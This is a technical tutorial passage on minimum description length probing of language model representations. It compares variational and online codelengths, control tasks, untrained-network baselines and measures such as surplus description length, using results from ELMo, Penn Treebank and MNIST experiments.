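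Ullrich and Louizos (2017) released layers for the method in *Tutorial BayesianCompressionForDL*, but only with the log-uniform prior. Each layer stores a mean and a variance for every weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. In the forward pass, the layer computes the mean and variance of each output, which takes two matrix multiplications instead of one, and then samples the output from a distribution with that mean and variance.

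A variational probe takes longer to train than an ordinary one. In this software, each weight starts with a standard deviation of about 0.011, which adds 5.8 bits to the codelength. The MLP probe has 2.07 million weights, so the model's initial codelength is about 12 million bits, more than twice the length of the uniform code for the Penn Treebank training set. Training has to widen nearly all of the weight distributions before the probe compresses anything. Voita and Titov trained for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate, because pruning needs long training. Louizos and colleagues raised the weight of the KL term gradually over the first 100 epochs, so that the network could learn something before the penalty removed its neurons.

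A fixed number of epochs also suits the bits-back argument, because it lets Bob repeat Alice's training without development labels. If Alice stops too soon, the codelength is longer than necessary but still valid, because any β gives a code.

Several details change the result:

- **The size of the KL term.** The software minimises the mean loss per example plus KL/N, where N is the number of training examples. Its MNIST example sets N to 60,000. With that value on the Penn Treebank, the KL term would count almost sixteen times too much, and training would prune too many neurons.
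- **The conversion to bits.** The codelength is (n × mean loss + KL)/ln 2. If the KL term had a reduced weight early in training, the final calculation must use its full value.
- **Random weights.** The formula needs the average loss over weights drawn from β. When someone switches the released layers to evaluation mode, they use the mean weights instead. For a linear probe, the loss at the mean weights is never higher than the average loss, so the codelength comes out too short. The remedy is to keep the sampling on and average the loss over several passes.
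- **The order of averaging.** Averaging the probabilities over several draws and then taking the logarithm also gives too small a number. Each draw needs its own logarithm.

### How the two codes compared on images

The variational code did much worse than the online code, although Blier and Ollivier had expected it to do well because its training minimises the codelength directly.

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | MNIST, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | CIFAR-10, test accuracy |
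|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Online | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

Elsewhere in the same paper, Blier and Ollivier report a variational codelength of 24.1 kilobits and an accuracy of 95.5% on MNIST, and an accuracy of 61.6% on CIFAR-10. With either set of figures, the variational code is more than five times as long as the online code on MNIST and about twice as long on CIFAR-10.

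The comparison uses the best network for each code. Small networks gave the shortest variational codelengths, while deep convolutional networks gave the shortest online ones. Blier and Ollivier suggest several causes for the gap. Training may not have found the best β. Even the best β may have been far from the posterior, because they used independent Gaussians, which cannot represent dependencies between weights. Or the exact Bayesian codelength may itself be longer than the online one. They doubt that the prior caused the gap, since other Gaussian priors and a conjugate prior gave similar results.

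Under strong assumptions, the two-part, Bayesian and online codelengths all approach nH(y | x) + (d/2) log₂ n bits for a model with d weights, but Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually satisfy none of those assumptions. The formula also gives far too high a codelength for probes. For the MLP probe on the Penn Treebank, the second term alone is about 20 million bits, or roughly 200 times the entire online codelength for ELMo's first layer.

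The variational code behaved as it should on random labels. Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST images with random labels, which such a network can memorise under ordinary training. With variational training, the part of the codelength that describes the model fell to zero, and the total settled at the codelength of the uniform code. With the true labels, the total was well below that of the uniform code, and about half of it described the model.

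Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar results on language representations, and they speculate that Blier and Ollivier found a gap because of their choice of variational method. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed. Blier and Ollivier's networks had to learn to recognise images from pixels, whereas a probe starts from representations that already contain much of the information it needs.

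### Priors that adapt to the weights

Under a fixed prior centred on zero, large weights take many bits to encode, even when thousands of them have the same value. An adaptive prior has parameters that Alice learns together with β. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* sought a prior suited to a network's weights in 2017. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, developed the idea for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians that a group of weights shares. If one of four equally likely components has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight that took 3.3 bits under N(0, 1) takes at most two, the number needed to choose the component. Bob also needs the mixture's parameters, but these are few when many weights share them.

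Shaw and colleagues prove that with such priors, the shortest available codelength can come within a constant of that of the best possible two-part code as the Transformer's layers and context grow. The constant does not depend on the data, but it may be large relative to a data set of ordinary size.

Their experiments show that training can end far above that minimum. They trained one Transformer from random weights and another from weights they had constructed by hand on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Both classified all the training strings correctly, but the model took 2.8 million bits to encode when it started from random weights and about 870 bits when it started from the hand-built ones. On longer strings, accuracy was 60.4% from random weights and 100% from the hand-built ones. The objective and the prior were the same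 in both cases, so the extra bits came from training. In a smaller network, they traced a similar failure to the learned prior, which had collapsed into a single broad peak instead of several narrow ones.

Parity is known to be hard for Transformers, and a small probe should be easier to train. Still, the result supports the first of Blier and Ollivier's explanations, and it shows that a more flexible prior does not help if training cannot make use of it. A researcher should retrain the probe from other starting weights and for longer before taking a long variational codelength as a sign that the property is hard to extract.

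### When the variational code is worth the trouble

The online code is the better default for most probing studies. It works with an ordinary probe, whereas the variational code needs new layers, a new loss and a choice of prior. The online code also usually takes less compute, because a variational probe trains for many more epochs and uses more compute per step.

The variational code is useful for finding out how complicated a probe the property requires. A single run gives separate codelengths for the model and the labels, and with Bayesian compression it also shows how many neurons the probe kept. On part-of-speech tags, for example, Voita and Titov's probes kept between 33 and 75 of the 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer.

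The variational code can also provide a useful second measurement when the online codelength depends heavily on how the data were divided. This can happen on a small dataset, where a few early labels can change the online codelength noticeably. The variational code does not split the data into blocks, so it has no first block sent at the uniform rate, and its formula does not depend on the order of the examples. If the prior is a proper distribution, the shorter of the two codelengths is the tighter bound.

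## Checking the measurement against control tasks and untrained networks

Either code can compress the labels well for reasons that have little to do with the property under study. Part-of-speech labels might compress thirtyfold because the representations organise words by grammatical role, or because a probe can recognise each word and look up its usual tag. Two comparisons help to separate these explanations. The first is a control task, in which the probe predicts meaningless labels from the same representations. The second uses the original labels with representations from an untrained network.

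### Control tasks and selectivity

In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assign each word type a random tag and use it for every occurrence of that type. They draw the tags according to their frequencies in the real corpus. A probe's accuracy can be at most the share of test words whose type occurred in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

The same method works for other tasks if the random rule fits their outputs. In dependency edge prediction, a probe predicts each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. The number of possible answers varies with the length of the sentence, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

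Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang used it to pick probes. They varied the size of the hidden layers, the amount of training data, the weight decay, the dropout and the number of training steps, and chose by hand a setting that did well on both selectivity and accuracy on the real task. For part-of-speech tagging, they chose the MLP probe with one hidden layer of 10 units. Limiting a linear probe to 10 dimensions also raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 points, while lowering its accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points.

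Choosing probe settings was harder for dependency edges, because raising selectivity lowered accuracy, and selectivity gives no rule for how much accuracy to give up. With default settings, the MLP probe had a selectivity of −0.7, so it was slightly better at memorising random rules than at finding heads. Strong weight decay raised its selectivity to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real task from 92.3% to 90.5%.

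Hewitt and Liang also found that unselective probes make different mistakes from selective ones. On part-of-speech tags, the MLP probe often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, while the linear probe did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP learned one cue for plurals and another for proper nouns and combined them itself, in which case its output is a poor guide to the distinctions in ELMo's representations.

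### Codelengths for real and control tags

Voita and Titov measured codelengths for part-of-speech tagging and its control task on the Penn Treebank, which has 950,028 training labels and 45 tags. They chose a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout. ELMo's layer 0 computes a word's vector from its characters alone, and layers 1 and 2 add context. Each cell in the table gives the real task first and the control task second.

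| Layer | Accuracy, % | Online code, kilobits | Variational code, kilobits | Units left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 | 406-33-49 / 427-214-137 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 | 664-55-35 / 824-272-260 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 | 750-75-41 / 815-308-481 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the meaningless control tags than on the real ones. A word such as "walk" has the same vector in every sentence at this layer. Its control tag never changes either, so a probe that has seen the word can always get that tag right, but its real tag depends on context, which layer 0 lacks. The real tags still have the shorter codelength, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the control tags. Words with similar spellings and uses have similar vectors and often share a real tag, so the probe can tag many words correctly before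 it has seen them in training, whereas it has to learn each word's control tag separately.

Voita and Titov say that codelengths for the control task are at least twice those for the real task. That holds for layers 1 and 2, where the ratios are 5.4 and 6.2 with the online code, but at layer 0 the ratio is only 1.7.

The last column comes from the variational probes, which started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. At layer 0, training left 406 inputs and hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags, compared with 427 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 137 units for the control tags. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives about 17,000 remaining weights for the real task and 127,000 for the control task. The control probes for layers 1 and 2 are also about seven times as large as the real ones. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a small probe that was still accurate,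 but here a single training run determined the size.

However, probe size can't replace codelength as a measure. The layer 0 probe for real tags has 17,000 weights and the layer 1 probe has 40,000, yet the layer 0 codelength is nearly twice as long. No probe can recover context from layer 0, so Alice needs the extra bits to send the labels that the small probe predicts badly.

### Why control labels still compress

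With the online code, the control labels compress by a factor of 16.9 at layer 0, 9.9 at layer 1 and 7.1 at layer 2, even though they are random. This is possible because each word type gets a random label once and keeps it. After Bob has learned the control tag for "walk", he can predict it at every later occurrence, as long as the probe can recognise the word from its vector.

For a rough estimate of the saving, suppose the 950,028 words belong to 40,000 types. Sending one tag for each type takes at most 40,000 × log₂ 45, or about 220,000 bits, while the uniform code for all the words takes 5.2 million. Labels without any linguistic regularity could then compress by a factor of almost 24. The uniform code is therefore a very weak baseline for a corpus in which words recur, and a compression of 15 or 20 on real tags might reflect only word identity.

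The control codelength rises from layer to layer because word identity becomes harder to recover as the network mixes in context, so it measures the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this criticism of control tasks. It obtains labels by prompting the model, without training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. That gap, the method's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although another test in the same study suggested the opposite ranking. The paper explains that Hewitt and Liang assume only the probe can learn the control labels, when the representations may already contain the information that determines them.

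### Random labels for every example

A stricter control draws a new random label for every example, so "walk" may be labeled a noun in one sentence and an adverb in the next. No code can compress such labels, because there are far more possible label sequences than short messages to encode them.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) makes this precise by counting the messages. The number with at most m bits is

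1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ = 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1.

Each sequence must have its own message, so the number of sequences with a message of m bits or fewer can't exceed the number of such messages. With 1,000 labels in four classes, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ equally likely sequences and fewer than 2¹⁹⁸¹ messages of 1,980 bits or fewer. The chance that a code saves 20 bits or more is therefore below 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 500,000.

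The argument makes no assumption about the probe, the representations or the training method. Blier and Ollivier stress that their version holds even for codes that depend on the inputs. The argument does not apply in the same way to Hewitt and Liang's control labels, which are independent across word types but not across individual words. It sets a minimum codelength for the 40,000 type labels, but the other 910,000 labels can add almost nothing to the codelength.

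This makes labels drawn at random for each example a good test of the software. If they are uniform over the classes, the online codelength should be at least n log₂ K, give or take a few bits. A codelength well below that means Bob could not decode the message, most likely because the program scored a block after training on it. The codelength is normally somewhat above n log₂ K, because a probe that trains on noise becomes overconfident, and the excess is the number of bits the overconfidence adds. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a model that forecasts time series, uses uniformly random labels with the online code and states that the codelength should be comparable to or above that of the uniform code.

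Shuffling the real labels is a common alternative. It keeps the class frequencies, so on a large dataset the codelength should be near n H(y), the length of the label-frequency code. If some classes are more common than others, a compression above 1 therefore doesn't indicate an error.

Random labels drawn separately for each example reveal much less about memorisation when the probe is scored by accuracy on new data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes vision-language models for the answers to multiple-choice questions and, as a control, draws a random letter from A to D for each question. It treats control accuracy above chance as a sign of probe capacity. But it scores its probes by cross-validation, and no probe, however large, can predict the random letter of a question it was not trained on. Control accuracy should therefore be about 25% for any probe, and selectivity is little more than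 accuracy minus chance. The study reports a selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer and below 10 at another position. These figures show that the probe predicts the answer much better from the first position, but they do not test whether the probe is too powerful.

### Matching the control to the shortcut

A useful control task preserves the shortcut that a researcher worries about and removes everything else the probe could use. For part-of-speech tags, the shortcut is word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, it is a vector's position in the chain of reasoning, because vectors from earlier positions succeed more often when patched into the model. Besides the control with one random label per position, the study shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. This preserves the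 success rate at every position but breaks the link between success and anything else in the vector. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls, so position alone does not account for their success. The average margin in AUROC was 0.284 on the LLaMA model and 0.263 on the Qwen model. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks successes above failures, and guessing scores 0.5.

The difference between two scores can also mislead when the control is much easier or harder than the real task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity while two language models train. For the length of a dependency and the depth of a word in the sentence's tree, selectivity rises steadily during training but is negative at every checkpoint in both models, because a label attached to a word type is easier to decode than one that depends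 on syntax. For statistics of short word sequences, the study puts different sequences in the training and test data, so the control probe cannot predict the test labels. Its R², the share of variance it explains, falls below zero, which makes selectivity higher than the real probe's score. Codelengths raise the same problem if a paper reports only the difference or ratio between the real and control tasks, so papers should report both codelengths.

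### An untrained network on seven tasks

To find out what training contributed, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy in which random orthonormal matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. The copy kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparison tests what the trained context layers add to random mixing of neighbouring words, not what the whole network has learned.

They trained probes on seven tasks: predicting part-of-speech tags, the types of phrases (constituents), grammatical relations between words (dependencies), categories of named entities, semantic roles such as agent, whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), and the relation between two phrases. The probe combined the vectors of the words in a phrase into one vector, then applied an MLP. The part-of-speech data are different from the Penn Treebank set and have 2.07 million training labels and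 48 tags. The table gives results for three of the tasks, with the trained network first and the untrained one second. Layer 0 is the same in both networks.

| Task | Layer | Accuracy, % | Online code, kilobits | Variational code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0 | 91.3 | 462 | 483 |
| | 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 209 / 273 |
| | 2 | 97.5 / 95.7 | 216 / 294 | 252 / 273 |
| Constituents | 0 | 75.9 | 1,149 | 1,181 |
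| | 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 603 / 877 |
| | 2 | 85.1 / 77.6 | 680 / 1,074 | 719 / 875 |
| Coreference | 0 | 89.9 | 60 | 57.4 |
| | 1 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 50.3 / 54.5 |
| | 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 55 / 65 | 56.8 / 54.3 |

On part-of-speech tags, the accuracy of the trained and untrained networks differs by only 2.1 points at layer 1, but the online codelength is 53% longer for the untrained network. Codelength therefore makes the benefit of training much easier to see. The untrained layer still shortens the code from 462 kilobits at layer 0 to 294, which is 62% of the saving that the trained layer achieves. The next table gives this share for all seven tasks, calculated from the codelengths that Voita and Titov report.

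| Task | Untrained layer 1's share of the trained saving, online | Same, variational |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 62% | 77% |
| Constituents | 12% | 53% |
| Dependencies | 68% | 71% |
| Entities | 38% | 46% |
| Semantic roles | 9% | 57% |
| Coreference | negative | 41% |
| Relations | 58% | 51% |

Voita and Titov conclude that the untrained network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one on every task. They compare compression values, and the relative gains differ when measured in bits. With the online code, part-of-speech compression rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 38.5 with random layers and 58.8 with trained ones, so the random layers give 41% of the gain in compression but 62% of the saving in bits. The conclusion has exceptions even when measured by compression. With the variational code, the values are 23.4, 41.4 and 54.0, which puts the untrained network closer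 to the trained one than to layer 0.

Their comparison also rests on a single random copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using many. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper trains linear probes on BERT and on 100 copies with fresh random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1),

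where B is the number of random copies and b is the number that score at least as well as the trained network. With 100 copies the smallest possible p is about 0.01, and with one copy it is 0.5. On part-of-speech tags, only BERT's middle layers stood out from the random copies. On the sentiment of film reviews, every layer did far better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from the random copies.

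The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no part-of-speech information. Much of it is already present in the word vectors and remains after the random layers, so the test measures what the trained network adds. The same test works with codelength if b is the number of random copies whose codelength is no longer than the trained network's. With the online code, each copy takes about as much computation as one ordinary probe, plus the computation for its representations, so 19 copies, enough for p = 0.05, are feasible in most studies.

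### How far the two codes agree

Voita and Titov report that the online and variational codes agree, and the two do agree on the Penn Treebank. With both codes, the codelength for real tags is shortest at layer 1, followed by layer 2 and then layer 0, while the control codelength rises from layer 0 to layer 2. The online code is longer in all six cases, by 6% to 17%.

The seven tasks and two context layers give 14 comparisons between the trained and the untrained network. The online code is shorter for the trained network in all 14, and the variational code is shorter in 13. The exception is coreference at layer 2, where the variational code takes 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the untrained one, while the online code takes 55 for the trained network and 65 for the untrained one. The accuracies suggest that the variational probe trained badly on the trained network's representations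 in this case. It reached 90.3% on them, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary probe, but on the untrained network both probes reached about 90.4%.

For constituents, the two codes differ in the other direction. On the untrained layer 1, the online code is 1,081 kilobits long and the variational code only 877. The ordinary probe was also less accurate here, at 77.6% against 81.4% for the variational probe. Semantic roles show the same pattern, with accuracies of 84.4% and 86.6%. Since every codelength is an upper bound, the shorter one is the better estimate, so the online code seems to understate how much the random layers contribute on these two tasks. The variational software may leave out a constant, but for this probe it is only about 8 kilobits, far too small to explain the 204-kilobit gap between the codes for constituents.

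The codes also rank the trained layers differently on two tasks. The variational code puts layer 1 ahead of layer 2 on all seven tasks, as Voita and Titov note. The online code puts layer 2 slightly ahead on relations (8.6 against 8.8 kilobits) and on entities (26 against 27). Before rounding, the entity codelengths are about 26.3 and 26.5 kilobits, based on the compression values of 19.9 and 19.8. Differences this small could easily come from chance, and Voita and Titov report repeated random seeds only for the Penn Treebank experiment. The variational gap on entities is larger, at 27 kilobits for layer 1 against 30 for layer 2.

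The two codes generally agree on large differences but can disagree on small ones, or when one of the probes trains poorly. They still agree more closely than in the image experiments, where the variational code was up to five times as long. When the codes disagree, the researcher should compare the two probes' accuracies before interpreting either codelength, because a probe with clearly lower accuracy probably gives a loose bound.

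### What agreement with selectivity shows

Both codelength and selectivity distinguish real tags from control tags, but they can rank representations in opposite orders. Hewitt and Liang found linear probes slightly more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). Layer 1 also has the shorter codelength on the real task, at 96 kilobits against 115. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength reverses the order, with a difference of 602 kilobits for layer 2 and 419 for layer 1.

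The two orders reflect different things. Real-task codelength measures how easily a probe can learn the tags by any route, including by recognising words. Memorising a word's tag takes bits, but it can shorten the total code. If a word occurs thousands of times and nearly always has the same tag, the few bits used to learn that tag save many more later. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes do better on layer 1 because word identity is easier to recover there, and a short codelength does not rule this out. A large gap between control and real codelengths does not prove that a layer represents grammar better either, since layer 2 could widen the gap merely by making words harder to recognise.

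Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy, nearly the same as on ELMo's layer 2, so accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was only 20.6 points on the untrained network and higher on layer 2, which suggests that the layer 2 probe relied less on recognising words. Voita and Titov's codelengths support the conclusion that training helped. On their larger dataset, encoding the labels takes 216 kilobits with layer 2 and 294 with the untrained network.

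*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) compares selectivity with a criterion from Pimentel and colleagues, which measures how much the probe's cross-entropy rises when the representations are replaced with randomised ones. Neither criterion accounts for the effort needed to learn the probe. The paper does not measure codelength, so it does not show whether control tasks and codelength agree.

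Their theoretical argument measures selectivity by cross-entropy instead of accuracy. If y is the real label, c the control label and x the representation, the cross-entropy on the control task minus that on the real task is

I(y; x) − I(c; x) + H(c) − H(y) + D_c − D_y,

where D_c and D_y measure how far each probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Zhu and Rudzicz treat the control label as independent of the representation, which makes I(c; x) zero. This is true of labels drawn for each example but false of labels drawn for each word type, since the word is largely recoverable from its vector. For choosing between probes on one representation, the mistake does little harm, because I(c; x) is then the same for every probe. Between layers it may change, and the difference in cross-entropy would change with it even if both layers held equal information about the real tags.

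Zhu and Rudzicz report that the two criteria "highly agree", but their experiment shows only weak agreement. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The Spearman rank correlations between the two rankings are 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They call this high because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlate just as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18, but that shows that all these rankings are unstable across probe settings. The evidence that codelength agrees with selectivity still comes mainly from the ELMo part-of-speech experiment, where the agreement is about distinguishing real labels from control labels, not about ranking layers.

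### Whether a control run is still needed

Voita and Titov argue that with MDL probing, a researcher can choose a reasonable probe without first tuning it against a control task to maximise selectivity. Their part-of-speech results support this, since codelength separated real from control labels in all ten probe settings and with all five random seeds they tried.

Papers that report compression instead of accuracy still need to include a suitable baseline. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) chooses compression because probes can do well with random labels or randomly initialised representations. But ELMo's untrained layers compress part-of-speech labels by a factor of 38.5, and a reader who saw only that number could not tell that the layers were random. Control labels with no linguistic content reach 16.9.

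For most studies the untrained network is the most useful baseline, because the usual question is what the network learned. The write-up should state which weights were random and how many untrained copies the researcher tried. Probing layer 0 as well takes little extra compute and shows how much of the result word identity can explain without context. A control task with one random label per type is useful when the same items recur throughout the data and the claim would fail if the probe were identifying individual items. A control with random labels drawn separately for each example needs only a few thousand examples. Researchers should run it first, since it can reveal a faulty training loop before the long runs begin.

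## Choosing how much data to measure on

A codelength grows with the number of labels encoded. It can grow faster for some representations than for others, so the representation with the shortest codelength can change as labels are added.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose there are four classes, so the uniform code takes 2 bits per label. With representation A, a probe learns almost at once and then stops improving, so every label takes 0.5 bits. With representation B, a probe learns nothing useful from the first 1,000 labels, which take 2 bits each, and every later label takes 0.1 bits. For n of at least 1,000, the codelengths are

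A: 0.5n

B: 2 × 1,000 + 0.1(n − 1,000) = 1,900 + 0.1n.

They are equal when 0.4n = 1,900, which gives n = 4,750. A has the shorter code below that size and B above it.

| n | A: bits | B: bits | A: compression | B: compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 4,750 | 2,375 | 2,375 | 4 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,900 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 11,900 | 4 | 16.8 |

Dividing by the uniform codelength does not remove the dependence on n. As n grows, B's compression rises from 1 to almost 17, although the representation has not changed. The ranking of A and B by held-out loss also reverses, but at a smaller n. A probe trained on 1,000 labels already predicts new ones better from B than from A, but the many bits needed to encode the early labels keep B's total codelength above A's until n reaches 4,750.

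B's codelength has a fixed part of 1,900 bits, which are needed for learning, and a part that grows with n. A's codelength has no fixed part but grows five times as fast. Marty and colleagues use the same arithmetic to predict which feature of an image a network will rely on. Their networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5, and could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. For each feature, they estimated a fixed number of bits and a number of bits per label, then calculated the dataset size at which one feature's total would fall below another's. Across their experiments, the predicted sizes correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks switched features. Probing compares representations rather than features within one input, but the trade-off is the same.

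### One curve behind several measures

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, relate the common measures to the loss-data curve. They average the loss over many training sets of each size, so the curve does not depend on a single sample. They also replace accuracy with loss, so all the measures use the same vertical axis.

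| Measure | Part of the curve | Researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Height at n | n |
| Mutual information | Height as n grows without limit | None |
| Codelength | Area under the curve from 0 to n | n |
| ε sample complexity | Smallest n at which the height is ε or less | ε |
| Surplus description length | Area between the curve and a line at height ε | ε |

The entry for mutual information assumes a probe flexible enough to learn the true relationship. The curve then levels off at the conditional entropy H(y | x), and a lower level means the representation contains more information about the label. No representation can score better than the raw input on this measure, because processing an input cannot add information about the label. Whitney and colleagues introduced the last two measures in the table.

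If one representation's curve is lower than another's at every size, that representation is at least as good on all five measures, whatever n or ε the researcher picks. The choice of n or ε can reverse the ranking only if the curves cross.

Whitney and colleagues construct an extreme case. Each input x is a string of d zeros and ones, and a fixed secret string s marks some of the positions. The label is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in the marked positions and 0 otherwise. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, flipped with a probability α below one half. The other is the raw input x.

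A probe given the noisy label can guess the bit it sees, which is right with probability 1 − α however few labels it has trained on, and no amount of training improves on that. A probe given the raw input can do no better than chance on a combination of positions that is linearly independent of those it has already seen. But each label gives one linear equation about s, so a learner with d independent equations can solve for s by Gaussian elimination and then make no mistakes.

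For d = 100 and α = 0.1, encoding the labels from the noisy label takes 0.469 bits per example, however large the dataset. Encoding them from the raw input needs at most 100 bits in total, one for each independent equation. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter code until about 213 examples, after which the raw input does. This assumes a learner that can do Gaussian elimination. Gradient descent often fails to learn parity, so with an ordinary MLP probe the switch might happen much later or not at all.

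### Reversals on ELMo and MNIST

Whitney and colleagues then looked for reversals in real data. They used Voita and Titov's code to probe ELMo's three layers for part-of-speech tags, with four random seeds at each dataset size. They also used eight seeds to compare three representations of MNIST digits: the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the raw pixels, and the eight-number summary from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. The table gives codelengths in nats, with the held-out loss per label after the slash.

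| Representation | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| | **n = 461** | **n = 474,838** |
| ELMo layer 0 | 885 / 0.75 | 92,403 / 0.17 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 1,009 / 0.74 | 52,649 / 0.08 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 1,018 / 0.87 | 65,469 / 0.09 |
| | **n = 60** | **n = 31,936** |
| CIFAR-10 network | 123 / 0.88 | 2,165 / 0.05 |
| Pixels | 147 / 1.54 | 5,002 / 0.10 |
| Autoencoder | 94 / 0.70 | 4,898 / 0.13 |

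Layer 0 has the shortest codelength with 461 labelled words but by far the longest with 474,838, when layer 1 has the shortest. A likely reason is that layer 0 ignores context, so a probe that has seen "the" a few times can tag it everywhere. That helps a lot when labels are scarce, but with more labels, most of the remaining errors involve words whose tag depends on context.

On MNIST, the autoencoder's summary gives the shortest code for 60 labels, and the CIFAR-10 network gives the shortest code for 31,936. The summary has only eight numbers, so a probe can learn from it quickly, but the summary seems to have lost some of the detail that separates similar digits.

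Whitney and colleagues conclude that the best representation can change with dataset size, whether it is chosen by held-out loss or by codelength. On MNIST, this happens with both measures. On ELMo, it happens only with codelength. Layer 1 has the lowest held-out loss at both sizes, although its lead over layer 0 at n = 461 is only 0.01 nats.

None of the small-dataset probes predicts well. The best one on MNIST has a loss of 0.70 nats, about 30% of the loss from uniform guessing. The probe on pixels has a longer codelength than the uniform code, which takes 138 nats for 60 labels. Whitney and colleagues object that codelength still ranks the candidates in such cases and does not show that all of them have failed.

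### Fixing the target loss instead

Their alternative is to choose a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and measure what it costs to reach it. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of training labels with which the probe's expected loss L(n) is at most ε:

εSC = min {n : L(n) ≤ ε}.

Surplus description length (SDL) adds up the loss above the target:

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where i runs from 1 to infinity. It is the number of extra bits that Alice would spend if she encoded an endless stream of labels with a learning probe instead of a fixed probe whose loss is ε. Once the curve has dropped below ε for good, further labels add nothing, so SDL stops growing. Codelength never stops growing unless the representation determines the labels completely.

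To estimate both measures, Whitney and colleagues trained probes at 10 to 20 dataset sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For each seed, they drew a random subset of the labels and new initial weights, and they averaged the held-out losses across seeds. For SDL, they multiplied the gap between each size and the next by the excess loss at the smaller size, and summed the products. The block-wise online code uses the same step-shaped approximation to the loss curve. For the sample complexity on ELMo, they trained at ten more sizes within the interval where the loss crossed ε. Their code ran many probes in parallel on one GPU, so each MNIST curve took about a minute per seed and the precise ELMo measurement took about an hour.

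If the loss is still above ε at the largest size, the estimate is only a lower bound. With ε = 0.1 nats, all six representations gave lower bounds on the small datasets, which is the warning that codelength lacks. On the large datasets, four of the six reached the target:

| Representation | SDL, nats | ε sample complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 0 | > 40,883 | > 474,838 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
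| ELMo layer 2 | 7,070 | 474,838 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 261 | 3,395 |
| Pixels | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | > 1,705 | > 31,936 |

A lower bound on SDL cannot be ranked as if it were an estimate. The autoencoder's lower bound of 1,705 is smaller than the 1,837 for pixels, but the autoencoder's loss is still 0.13, so each further label adds about 0.03 nats. If the loss stayed at that level, the autoencoder's SDL would exceed the pixels' SDL after another 4,400 labels and keep growing without limit.

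The SDL values for ELMo are also inconsistent with the codelengths in the same paper. By definition, SDL cannot be less than the codelength minus εn. For layer 1 that minimum is 52,649 − 47,484 = 5,165 nats, but the reported value is 2,765. For layer 2 the minimum is 17,985 and the reported value is 7,070. Perhaps the two calculations used different sets of training sizes. Layer 1 has the lower value either way, and the MNIST values are consistent.

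In the paper's formal procedure, an SDL estimate counts as complete only if the measured loss has fallen to ε/2, which allows for measurement error. In the paper's tables, a loss at or just below ε was enough. Under the stricter rule, ELMo's layers 1 and 2 and the MNIST pixels would also have lower bounds instead of estimates.

### What the choice of target costs

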